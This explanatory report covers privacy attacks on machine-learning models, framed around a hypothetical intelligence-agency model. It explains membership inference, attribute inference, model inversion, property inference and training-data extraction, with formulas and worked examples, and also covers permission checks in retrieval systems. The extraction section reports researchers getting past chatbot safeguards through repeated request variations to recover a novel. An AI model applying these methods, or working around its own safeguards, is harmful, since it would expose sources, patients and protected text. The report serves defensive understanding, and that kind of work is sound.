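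According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), in most attacks the attacker computes a score for the record and compares it with a threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other records the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. A looser threshold raises both rates.

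### Three ways to score a record

The simplest score is the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the record. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the loss is −ln(p), which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. For a passage of text, the attacker averages the loss over the tokens. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, so these records, called members, tend to have lower losses than others. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues proposed classifying a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold.

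Guessing that a record was in the training data because the model's loss on it is low takes one query and no preparation, but it can't distinguish a record the model trained on from one that is merely easy to predict. The routine header on a diplomatic cable has a low loss whether or not that cable was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried the method on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 25,000 images for training and holding back another 25,000. Only 48 percent of the images in the lowest 1 percent of losses were members, and none in the highest 1 percent were. The method was therefore useless for confirming membership but good at ruling it out, which could still help a counterintelligence officer who wants to know which missing documents never reached an adversary.

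Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate method in 2017, the membership test on the Sandia slides. The attacker trains a surrogate, called a *shadow model*, and a second model that learns to recognise members from the shadow model's scores. In a toy example from Kegelmeyer and colleagues, the attacker sorts the shadow model's category scores for each record from highest to lowest and keeps the top three. These are 0.69, 0.15 and 0.11 for one member, and 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21 for one non-member. From many such rows, the second model learns that members get more lopsided scores. The attacker then queries the target model about an unknown record and gets 0.69, 0.15 and 0.11, for which the second model gives a 0.83 probability of membership.

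Both methods still judge hard and easy records by the same standard. The *likelihood-ratio attack* of Carlini and colleagues works out a separate standard for each record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, including the record in half of them and leaving it out of the rest.
2. He queries every shadow model about the record and converts the probability p of the correct answer into φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the same step that exposed the ship classifier's weights. The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
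3. He computes the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the record (μ_in and σ²_in) and for those that didn't (μ_out and σ²_out).
4. He queries the target, converts its answer to φ_obs, and computes the ratio

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the record was in the training data.

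Suppose a classifier identifies types of ship from photographs, and for one photograph it gives the correct type a probability of 0.953, so φ_obs is 3.0. The shadow models trained on this photograph average 3.0 and the others average 1.0, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The target's output is then about 7.4 times as likely if the photograph was in its training data as if it was not. For a second photograph, of a distinctive ship, the target also gives 0.953, but the shadow models average 3.2 with the photograph and 3.0 without it, with the same variance. The ratio is then 0.98, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A loss threshold would treat the two photographs identically.

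Carlini and colleagues also describe an *offline* version that needs less computation. The attacker trains only shadow models that leave the record out, then estimates how unusual the target's confidence would be for such a model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack did with the same number of shadow models.

### Why average accuracy misleads

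Early papers reported an attack's overall accuracy, meaning how often it correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on both overall accuracy and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Their test data included CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories, and WikiText, which is encyclopedia text.

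| Attack | Correct guesses overall, CIFAR-10 | Members identified, CIFAR-10 | Members identified, CIFAR-100 | Members identified, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not tested |
| Outliers only (Long) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

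The attack by Long and colleagues has the worst overall accuracy in the table because it makes high-confidence predictions only for unusual records, but it identifies seven times as many CIFAR-10 members as the shadow-model attack.

Carlini and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to Heron, the imaginary model fine-tuned on 50,000 reports about arms smuggling. Suppose one attack identifies 50 particular reports with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another is right 50.05 percent of the time about any report. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first could expose the sources behind 50 reports, while the second is practically useless.

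### How many accusations are right

Even an attack with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the records it flags if members are rare. Suppose a counter-intelligence service has 1,000,000 documents from its own government, and 10,000 of them are in a foreign model's training data. Its attack has a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The attack flags 500 of the 10,000 members, but it also flags 990 of the 990,000 non-members. About a third of the 1,490 flagged documents are therefore members.

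Now suppose the service tests only documents that it already thinks are as likely as not to be in the training data. The same attack is then right in 98 percent of its accusations. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the general formula, where π is the share of candidates that are members, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

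share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In this example the true-positive rate is 50 times the false-positive rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 50. Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, and even odds become 50 to 1. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already suspects that a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much a positive result can multiply the odds.

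An agency can't take much comfort from the first figure either. The attack has cut a million documents to 1,490, and a security service may well be willing to investigate three apparent leaks to find a real one. Jebreel and colleagues argue that lower precision weakens an accusation as evidence and gives the individual some deniability, but they don't claim that it removes the risk, since a flagged record may still be worth investigating.

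They also doubt that a real attacker could keep his false-positive rate as low as the papers assume. Researchers usually set the threshold using the target's own training data. An attacker doesn't have that data, so he has to set the threshold on his shadow models and hope it works on the target. When Jebreel and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to avoid *overfitting* (fitting the training records much more closely than new ones), they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent and got 0.033 percent on average, though the rate varied enormously from model to model. On average, 91 percent of the attack's membership claims were right if 10 percent of the candidates were members, and 67 percent if 1 percent were.

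### General language models

Attackers have done worst at identifying text used in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from an enormous body of general text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Duan and colleagues, became the standard reference for the view that these attacks mostly fail. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues cite it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) for the finding that attacks often barely beat random guessing in a controlled test. The usual explanation is that each text is a tiny part of the data and the model trains on it only once or a few times, so the text leaves little trace.

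Hayes and colleagues asked whether the attacks were too weak. They pretrained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 shadow models for each likelihood-ratio attack. Nobody had tried this attack at that scale because it requires pretraining many models. They measured success by *AUC*, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models trained in the usual way, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest it was 0.553.

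Of the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members of one model's training set, 713 were, but half of the candidates were members to begin with. By the formula above, if only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about 2.4 percent of such accusations would have been right. Even this result came from a well-funded team that had trained its shadow models on samples of the same text collection.

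It can also be unclear what counts as a member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a reworded copy of a secret may reveal the secret without matching the original. Intelligence reports often paraphrase their source material. If a report in Heron's training data summarised a harbour clerk's memo, a test on the memo's exact wording could come back negative even though the agency had the memo.

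### Tests that only detected the date

Other researchers had reported much better results against pretrained models, with AUCs of about 0.8. Critics found that an attacker could pass many of these tests without using the model. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and wording, so an article that mentions Covid-19 vaccines is obviously from the second. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues built a classifier that only counted words and never queried the model. It identified 94.7 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, far better than the best real attack on the same benchmark.

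A later benchmark by Duan and colleagues avoided the date problem, but it excluded non-members that overlapped too much with the training text, which left the non-members with a different mix of text from the members. On some versions of the benchmark, word counts alone distinguished members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using models whose developers had published snapshots from partway through training and the order in which the texts were used. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, those used just before a snapshot differ from those used just after it only in whether the snapshot was trained on them. Word-counting classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, as expected with shuffled texts. On models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5. One attack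 did identify 2.5 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent on the smallest model, but its advantage shrank on the larger ones. Wang and colleagues tested no models with more than 7 billion weights, and they note that some kinds of text, particularly computer code, may be easier to detect.

A real attacker could make the same mistake as the early researchers. If he compares memos from before Heron's training with memos from after it, a high score may show only which memos are older. But he may not care why his guesses are right. If he knows when the agency trained Heron and on what subject, he can guess some of the memos in its training data without querying it, and no protection on the model can stop him.

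### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and often repeats it, and repetition makes training records easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. On a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten.

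*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs no shadow models. It compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model assign to the correct token, looking only at positions where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong one. Training on a passage changes little where the model already predicts the correct token confidently, but it sharply raises the probability of correct tokens that started out improbable, though often not enough to make them the model's first choice. The attacker treats that rise as evidence that the passage was in the training data.

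The attacker first gets the probability that the base model and the fine-tuned model each assign to every token in the passage. He keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice was wrong, and at each one he subtracts the base model's log probability from the fine-tuned model's. He then adds up the rises and the falls separately and divides the first total by the second. Suppose the five tokens he keeps from the clerk's memo give differences of +0.9, +0.6, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.3. The rises add up to 1.9 and the falls to 0.5, so the score is 3.8. For a memo that Heron had never trained on, the score should be closer to 1.

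Ilić and colleagues tested this on language models that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 news passages, and they held out another 10,000 as non-members. In some cases they adjusted all the model's weights (*full fine-tuning*), and in others they trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, using a common method called LoRA. The last column below is calculated from their results at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, using the formula for accusations.

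| Model | Fine-tuning | Members identified at 1% false positives | Members identified at 0.1% false positives | Accusations right if 1 candidate in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% | 77% |
| GPT-2 | Adapter | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% | 91% |
| GPT-2-XL | Adapter | 7.7% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
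| Llama-2 | Adapter | 17.6% | 4.3% | 30% |

A hidden difference in date or topic probably doesn't explain these results. The attack did little better than chance on the adapter version of GPT-2, which used the same texts. If the attack were only picking up differences between the texts, it should have worked there too.

For an agency, the choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter may matter more than which model it buys. But an adapter isn't a reliable defence. Its advantage shrinks as models get larger, and the models on classified networks are probably much larger than the ones tested. On a different collection of news text, the attack identified 46.7 percent of the members of an adapter-tuned Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Ilić and colleagues also tested only one adapter configuration. Training for fewer passes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In a smaller test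 on GPT-2-XL, the attack identified 54.1 percent of members after one pass and 90.2 percent after three, again at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Jebreel and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 10.3 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent when the classifier badly overfitted its training data. Standard measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7 percent, and fine-tuning a pretrained model reduced it to 0.5 percent. The classifiers also became more accurate.

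The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Jebreel and colleagues compared fine-tuning an image classifier with training one from scratch on the same small dataset. Ilić and colleagues attacked language models, where the alternative to fine-tuning is pretraining on a vast dataset. A language model also assigns a probability to every token, so a single passage gives the attacker a hundred or more measurements, while an image gives only one set of category scores. An agency that carefully fine-tunes a small image classifier can probably expect attackers to identify few training records reliably, but it shouldn't assume the same of a language model fine-tuned on its reports.

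### What the attacker must already hold

All of these methods require the attacker to already have the record. A foreign service can't use them on an American officer's account of a secret meeting, because it has never seen the text. But it can use them on documents its own side wrote, such as the harbour clerk's memo, to find out whether the other side has a copy.

A government whose message was intercepted has the exact wording, so it can test whether the message was in the training data. A positive result suggests that somebody is reading its traffic. The government can then change its codes, and the agency may lose every later message on that channel. An image from an undisclosed sensor is harder to test because the country it shows doesn't normally have a copy. If one leaked, the test could help show that it was genuine.

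A service could also write its own records to test. Suppose it gives each of 20 clerks a version of the same memo with a different odd detail, and an accomplice later tests all 20 versions on Heron. The versions share a date and a topic, so differences in date or topic can't produce a false signal. If one version was in the training data, the other 19 serve as non-members for comparison. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that unusual records have an outsized effect on a model, which would make the odd details easier to detect. The test fails if the agency's report paraphrases the memo and leaves the detail out.

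The attacker also needs the model's probabilities, and an ordinary chat window shows only text. Some attacks use only the final answer, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether these work at low false-positive rates. Someone who captures a device containing the model can compute the probabilities. Seeing the weights adds little more, since Jebreel and colleagues report that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones.

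The attacker's other requirements depend on the method. The attack by Ilić and colleagues requires the base model or a similar public one, which is easy to get if the agency started from a model with published weights. The likelihood-ratio attack requires data resembling the training set and a good idea of the model's design. For CIFAR-10, each shadow model used in this attack takes six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day on one machine. For Heron, the attacker would need thousands of secret reports much like the agency's own and enough computing power to fine-tune a language model hundreds of times. A large intelligence service might have both, but a lone insider almost certainly wouldn't and would have to rely on the loss threshold or a comparison with the base model.

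## What can be recovered about the people, places and documents behind a model?

With membership inference, an attacker learns whether a model was trained on a record he already has. Other attacks recover things he doesn't know, such as a missing fact about a person, a face, the make-up of the whole dataset, or the text of a document. Researchers have done all of this on unclassified models, and in one recent experiment three commercial chatbots reproduced most of a Harry Potter novel. But some of the early results, especially those about personal facts, came more from good guessing than from anything the model had stored.

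### Filling in a missing fact

Attribute inference starts from a record that the attacker knows in part. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tried it on a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. The model uses the patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes. The attacker knows the patient's background and the dose that the patient really takes, and he wants to know one of the genes. He also knows how common each value is and how large the model's errors usually are, because medical studies often publish both. He then works as follows:

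1. He writes out every complete record that fits the facts he knows, trying each possible value for the ones he doesn't.
2. He runs each record through the model and notes the predicted dose.
3. He gives each record a weight, which is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, multiplied by how common the record's values are.
4. He adds up the weights of all the records that share a gene variant, and picks the variant with the largest total.

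As a formula, the total for a variant t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

where the sum runs over the candidate records x that contain t. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the prediction, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of y when the model predicts f(x), and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of people with the value xᵢ.

Suppose the gene is the only unknown, the patient takes 22 milligrams a week, and the model is typically wrong by about 10 milligrams. The invented numbers below score the fit as the height of a bell curve, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

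| Gene variant | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit with 22 mg | Share × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.36 | 42 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| A/G | 0.34 | 33 mg | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| A/A | 0.30 | 23 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An attacker who would otherwise guess G/G, the most common variant, can use the model to pick A/A instead, which has a 56 percent chance of being right.

In the real experiment, always guessing the most common variant of one gene was right for 36 percent of patients. The attack was right for up to 58 percent, only five points below a model built specifically to predict the gene. For the second gene, guessing the most common variant was right 75 percent of the time, and the attack did no better. The attacker needed only black-box access in both cases.

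The officer looking for Heron's source makes the same kind of calculation. He enters a version of the same sentence for each department of the port authority, then multiplies the probability Heron assigns to each version by the share of staff who work in that department. This requires numerical scores, as do most membership tests.

### How much of this is guessing?

Fredrikson and colleagues built their model from the records of 2,644 patients and tested their attack on both those patients and 853 others. For the gene they could predict, the attack was only about three points more accurate on the patients in the training data. Most of the 22-point gain therefore did not depend on whose records went into the model, and a patient who had refused to take part would have been almost as exposed.

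Statisticians call filling in missing values from known ones *imputation*. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argued in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that most attribute inference is imputation. If the port's night workers are mostly pilots, anybody who knows this can guess that a source who works nights is a pilot. An attacker who gets that answer from Heron has learned only what he could have guessed from a staff list.

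To separate the two, Jayaraman and Evans gave two attackers the same sample of outside data but let only one use the model. Anything extra that attacker gets right must come from the model. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records and asked each attacker to choose, from 10,000 of those patients, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Choosing at random would be right 28 percent of the time. The attacker with access to the model combined the model's output with its own guesses.

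| Outside records the attacker has | Right without the model | Right with black-box access | Right with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 outside records, using the model improved the results by no more than the margin of error. The black-box score alone did no better than chance at any sample size. Earlier attacks also did poorly. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of the four attacks that Jayaraman and Evans tried.

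With white-box access, by contrast, the attacker could look for neurons whose output rose when a record had the value he wanted, then average the ten that tracked it most closely. This helped most when he knew little to begin with. On census data in which about 6 percent of records belonged to Asian respondents, an attacker with 500 outside records was right 25 percent of the time by guessing and 82 percent of the time by using the neurons.

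Even so, Jayaraman and Evans think the neurons revealed general patterns the network had learned about the population rather than individual records. The attack still worked after they removed the most exposed patients and retrained the network. They argue that this is a privacy breach when the attacker has no other way to learn the patterns, although some researchers would say it isn't one, since models are meant to learn general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans's argument seems right for a classified system, because nobody can buy a sample of the people an intelligence agency recruits.

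The officer in the harbour case is in both positions. He has his own government's personnel files, so his information on who works nights in each department is far better than anything in Heron. But he may have caught only a handful of the agency's sources, so he knows little about the kind of person it approaches. If Heron's weights encode a pattern in those choices, such as mid-career clerks passed over for promotion, he is like the attacker with 50 records. He would probably need the weights to exploit that pattern, though, and these experiments used small networks and tables of data, not language models.

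The guessing objection doesn't explain every result. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. BigML, the company hosting the trees, showed users how many training records had followed each path. Suppose an attacker knows that a woman took the survey and knows all her answers except whether she had cheated on her partner. If a "no" would send her down a path that no respondent followed, her answer must have been "yes". An attack that weighed the possible answers by these counts produced no false positives for people in the training data, and did much worse on everyone else. That gap is good evidence that the trees leaked information about particular people. The 2014 method, which did not use the counts, wrongly concluded almost 60 percent of the time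 on the same kind of data that a respondent had watched pornography.

### From a name to a face

In *model inversion*, the attacker works backwards from a model's label to an input that fits it. The 2015 paper did this with face recognisers that return a confidence score for each person they were trained to recognise. As in the Sandia slides, the attacker starts with a name and keeps altering an image to raise the score for that name.

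An attacker who has the weights can calculate how to change every pixel at once. One with only black-box access must change one pixel at a time and observe how the score changes. The pictures had 10,304 pixels, so a single step could take more than 10,000 queries. With the weights, a reconstruction often took as little as 1.4 seconds, though the more complex recognisers took 10 to 20 minutes.

Fredrikson and colleagues then asked paid online workers to use the reconstructed face to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest recogniser, workers were right more than 80 percent of the time on average, and the most skilled workers were right close to 95 percent of the time. Reconstructions from the other two recognisers were worse, but workers still did far better than chance.

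The attacker gets the image that the model associates most strongly with a name, not a photograph from the training set. The image looks like the person because every training image with that label shows the same face. If the labels were types of vehicle, he would get a blend of many vehicles. He might learn from it which features the model relies on, but not what the agency had photographed or where.

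Later methods also use public images. *The Secret Revealer* first trains a generator, a network that produces images, on public pictures to learn what faces generally look like. The attacker then searches only among plausible faces rather than all possible pixel patterns. This improved identification by about 75 percent over earlier work. The same paper proves that more predictive models are more exposed to inversion, because both prediction and inversion depend on a strong link between the features and the label. If so, an agency can't expect a very accurate face recogniser to be hard to invert.

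*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* reports that the best previous attack on a leading face recogniser produced images whose top match was the right person 45 percent of the time. It attributes the failures to poor attack design rather than a lack of memorised information, and it uses the target model to adapt what the attacker learns from public images. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model does not expose its training data.

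A generator makes every face look realistic, including features the target model holds no information about, so an attacker can't easily tell a recovered scar from an invented one. Faces also suit these methods unusually well, because public examples are plentiful and each label stands for one person. Satellite and radar images have neither advantage, and a generator trained on commercial images may poorly match what a secret sensor produces.

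Kegelmeyer and colleagues described a way to recover an exact image instead of a typical one. An image network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers. An attacker who has the network's weights and one layer's numbers for a particular image can search for an input that would produce the same numbers. If a drone sent such numbers to a ground station instead of the picture, someone who intercepted the numbers and took the weights from a captured drone of the same type might be able to reconstruct the picture.

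This kind of inversion doesn't apply directly to Heron, because Heron returns words and has no separate label for each person. A face recogniser at the agency's front door is a more likely target. Suppose its training photographs include officers who now work abroad under false names. A foreign service that had the device and a list of real names could reconstruct the officers' faces and look for them in airport footage.

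### Facts about the whole dataset

An attacker can also use *property inference* to learn something about the training data as a whole without learning anything about a single record. For example, the ship classifier that an insider could copy with four questions returned 0.119 for a ship with none of the three facts it uses. If the classifier fits its data well, roughly 12 percent of such ships in the agency's files carried arms. This figure doesn't identify any ship, and deleting one ship from the files would hardly change it. But a smuggling network could learn something from it about how many of its inconspicuous voyages the agency knows about.

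In 2018, Ganju and colleagues described how to infer properties of a neural network's training data that no single output reveals. Say an attacker wants to know whether most of the images used to train a ship-spotting model came from one radar satellite. He assembles many training sets, some made up mostly of that satellite's images and some not, and trains a shadow model on each. Then he trains a classifier to tell the two groups of shadow models apart by their weights, and gives it the weights of the real model.

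The order of the neurons makes a network's weights hard to classify. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of only ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and a classifier that read the weights as a plain list would have difficulty identifying them as the same network. Ganju and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the neurons into a standard order, or by using a classifier that ignores their order.

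This attack needs white-box access and a supply of images that resemble the agency's, so it suits a state that has captured a device. An attacker with black-box access might still get a hint by checking whether the model does better on images with one satellite's characteristic noise.

The loss could be serious even though no record leaks. The share of images that come from one satellite shows how heavily the agency relies on it, and so whether it is worth jamming. With Heron, the officer might learn that most reports on his port came from intercepted calls and not from people, which would expose one of the agency's methods. He would then stop looking for a disloyal clerk and replace the telephones.

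### Text that a model has memorised

Training-data extraction reveals the most, because the attacker gets the document itself. It works on text the model has *memorised*, meaning that its weights encode the text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, and a match that long almost never happens by chance.

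Each time a passage recurs in training, the weights shift to make each of its words more likely to follow the words before it. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated more often, and that an attacker recovers more by supplying a longer piece of the passage. Long passages are harder to extract in one attempt. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will complete 50 tokens without a mistake about 60 percent of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts.

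In 2021, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first well-known extraction from a large language model. They recovered passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and contact details. Wang and Luan note that this work turned extraction into a form of membership inference. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text, then uses a membership test to pick out the passages it probably memorised. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. The longest passage they recovered word for word was just over 4,000 characters, about two pages.

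*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Cooper and others recovered a whole Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights. They supplied a short opening and had full control over how the model chose its words. Commercial chatbots don't give users that control, and their developers train them to refuse such requests.

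Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. The team saw only the models' text output, not their probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the team got past their safeguards by trying many variations of the request. The table gives the best single run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

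| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The shares are probably underestimates, since the team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that the developer's safeguards worked for longer, not that the model had memorised less. As a check, the team tried a novel published after all four models had finished training and recovered none of its text.

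Harry Potter was a favourable case. The team chose mostly books that Llama was already known to have memorised heavily, and in most of the other runs they recovered 10 percent or less. All four models are now old, and public results on their successors would be a better guide to what agencies run today. But models have been getting larger, and larger models memorise more.

### From novels to intelligence reports

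Extraction requires the least access of all these attacks, since an ordinary account with a chat window is enough. It also requires few requests. An accomplice typing one a minute could make the Claude run's 480 requests in an eight-hour day, whereas copying Heron's behaviour would take him months.

Rarity protects most intelligence reports. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while a given report may appear only once in Heron's training data. Fine-tuning narrows this difference, and the membership attacks on fine-tuned models showed that individual passages can leave clear traces in a model's probabilities. Such a trace doesn't mean the model will write out the passage, and those experiments didn't test whether it would.

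Some text in an agency's files is repeated far more often than the rest. Analysts quote the same important cable in dozens of assessments, and a source's code name may appear in every report he contributes to. A cable quoted that often is likely to be among the agency's most sensitive. Removing duplicate documents before training would leave many of these repetitions in place, because they occur in documents that otherwise differ.

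The attacker also needs the opening words of a document. Anyone can find the first line of a novel, but the officer has never seen the agency's reports. If the reports all begin with a standard heading that gives a date, a place and a subject, he can make up a heading, and a former employee could tell him the format.

The spy's greater difficulty is telling whether the model's output is real or invented. Ahmed and colleagues could check the output against the printed book. When they asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced fluent scenes with the right characters and plot, but no passage matched the novel closely enough to count as extracted. A spy who received an equally fluent report about a customs clerk would have no original to check it against. He could ask the public base model for the same report and see whether it invents the same clerk, or look for details that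 he can confirm in his own files. A wrong answer may still do harm, since his service might arrest someone because of a report that Heron had made up.

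## Does it help to keep secrets out of the model and look them up instead?

Keeping secrets out of the weights helps because a model can't repeat a document it never received. Looking up documents when a user asks a question, called *retrieval*, lets an agency decide which documents the model gets for each user. This works only if the documents carry correct permission labels and the software checks those labels before it searches. Retrieval also gives no control over the text once it is in the prompt. In experiments published in 2026, language models revealed hints about secrets in their prompts without stating the secrets themselves.

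### From a question to an answer

Suppose the agency had never fine-tuned Heron on its 50,000 smuggling reports and had put them all in the document store instead. The software would then work like this:

1. It splits every report into passages of a few paragraphs and attaches the report's permissions to each passage.
2. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
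3. When an analyst asks a question, the software looks up her permissions and excludes every passage she isn't allowed to read.
4. It turns her question into a vector and searches the remaining passages for the most similar ones.
5. It adds the best few passages to her question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

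cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a toy system with two numbers per vector, a question about warships in the Persian Gulf might become (0.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Navy report on American ships in the Gulf | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
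| Covert source's report on Chinese ships in the Gulf | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Canteen menu from a Gulf base | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

A search for the two best-matching passages would return the covert source's report. The search ranks passages only by subject matter, so only the permission check keeps that report from someone who shouldn't see it.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a Fortune article, gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who covers Iraq should not read covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology. If the agency trained one model on all its files, she could ask it for the real names of sources in Asia. With retrieval, her AI assistant searches only a library of documents for her work on Iraq. When she asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds recent classified reports and passes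 them to a commercial model on secure servers. When she asks about Chinese sources, it finds nothing because her library holds no reports on China, and the model was never trained on any.

Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares files for such libraries, so he has a commercial interest in the approach. But his reasoning doesn't depend on how well his product works.

### Where to check permissions

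*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions. The strongest is to build separate libraries, but this means duplicating documents. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access, so an agency would need a great many libraries or would have to search several and merge the results. The second is to keep one library and filter by label during the search, although a policy change may then mean relabelling every passage. The third is to search everything and remove the forbidden passages before they reach the model. This is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the forbidden text has already left the store and a single faulty filter would let it through.

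*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) adapts label filtering to NATO's classification levels. Each user has one clearance level and one or more roles, and the search covers only documents that both the clearance and the roles permit. The roles serve as a rough form of need-to-know, so a personnel officer with a Secret clearance couldn't search Secret battle plans. Özgür and Uygun proposed this design but didn't test it.

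Some similar systems have been tested. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. It cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which a system that checked permissions after the search exposed forbidden text in 86.1 percent of queries. In another experiment it cites, checks inside the database cut leaks between organisations from 2 in 1,000 queries to none.

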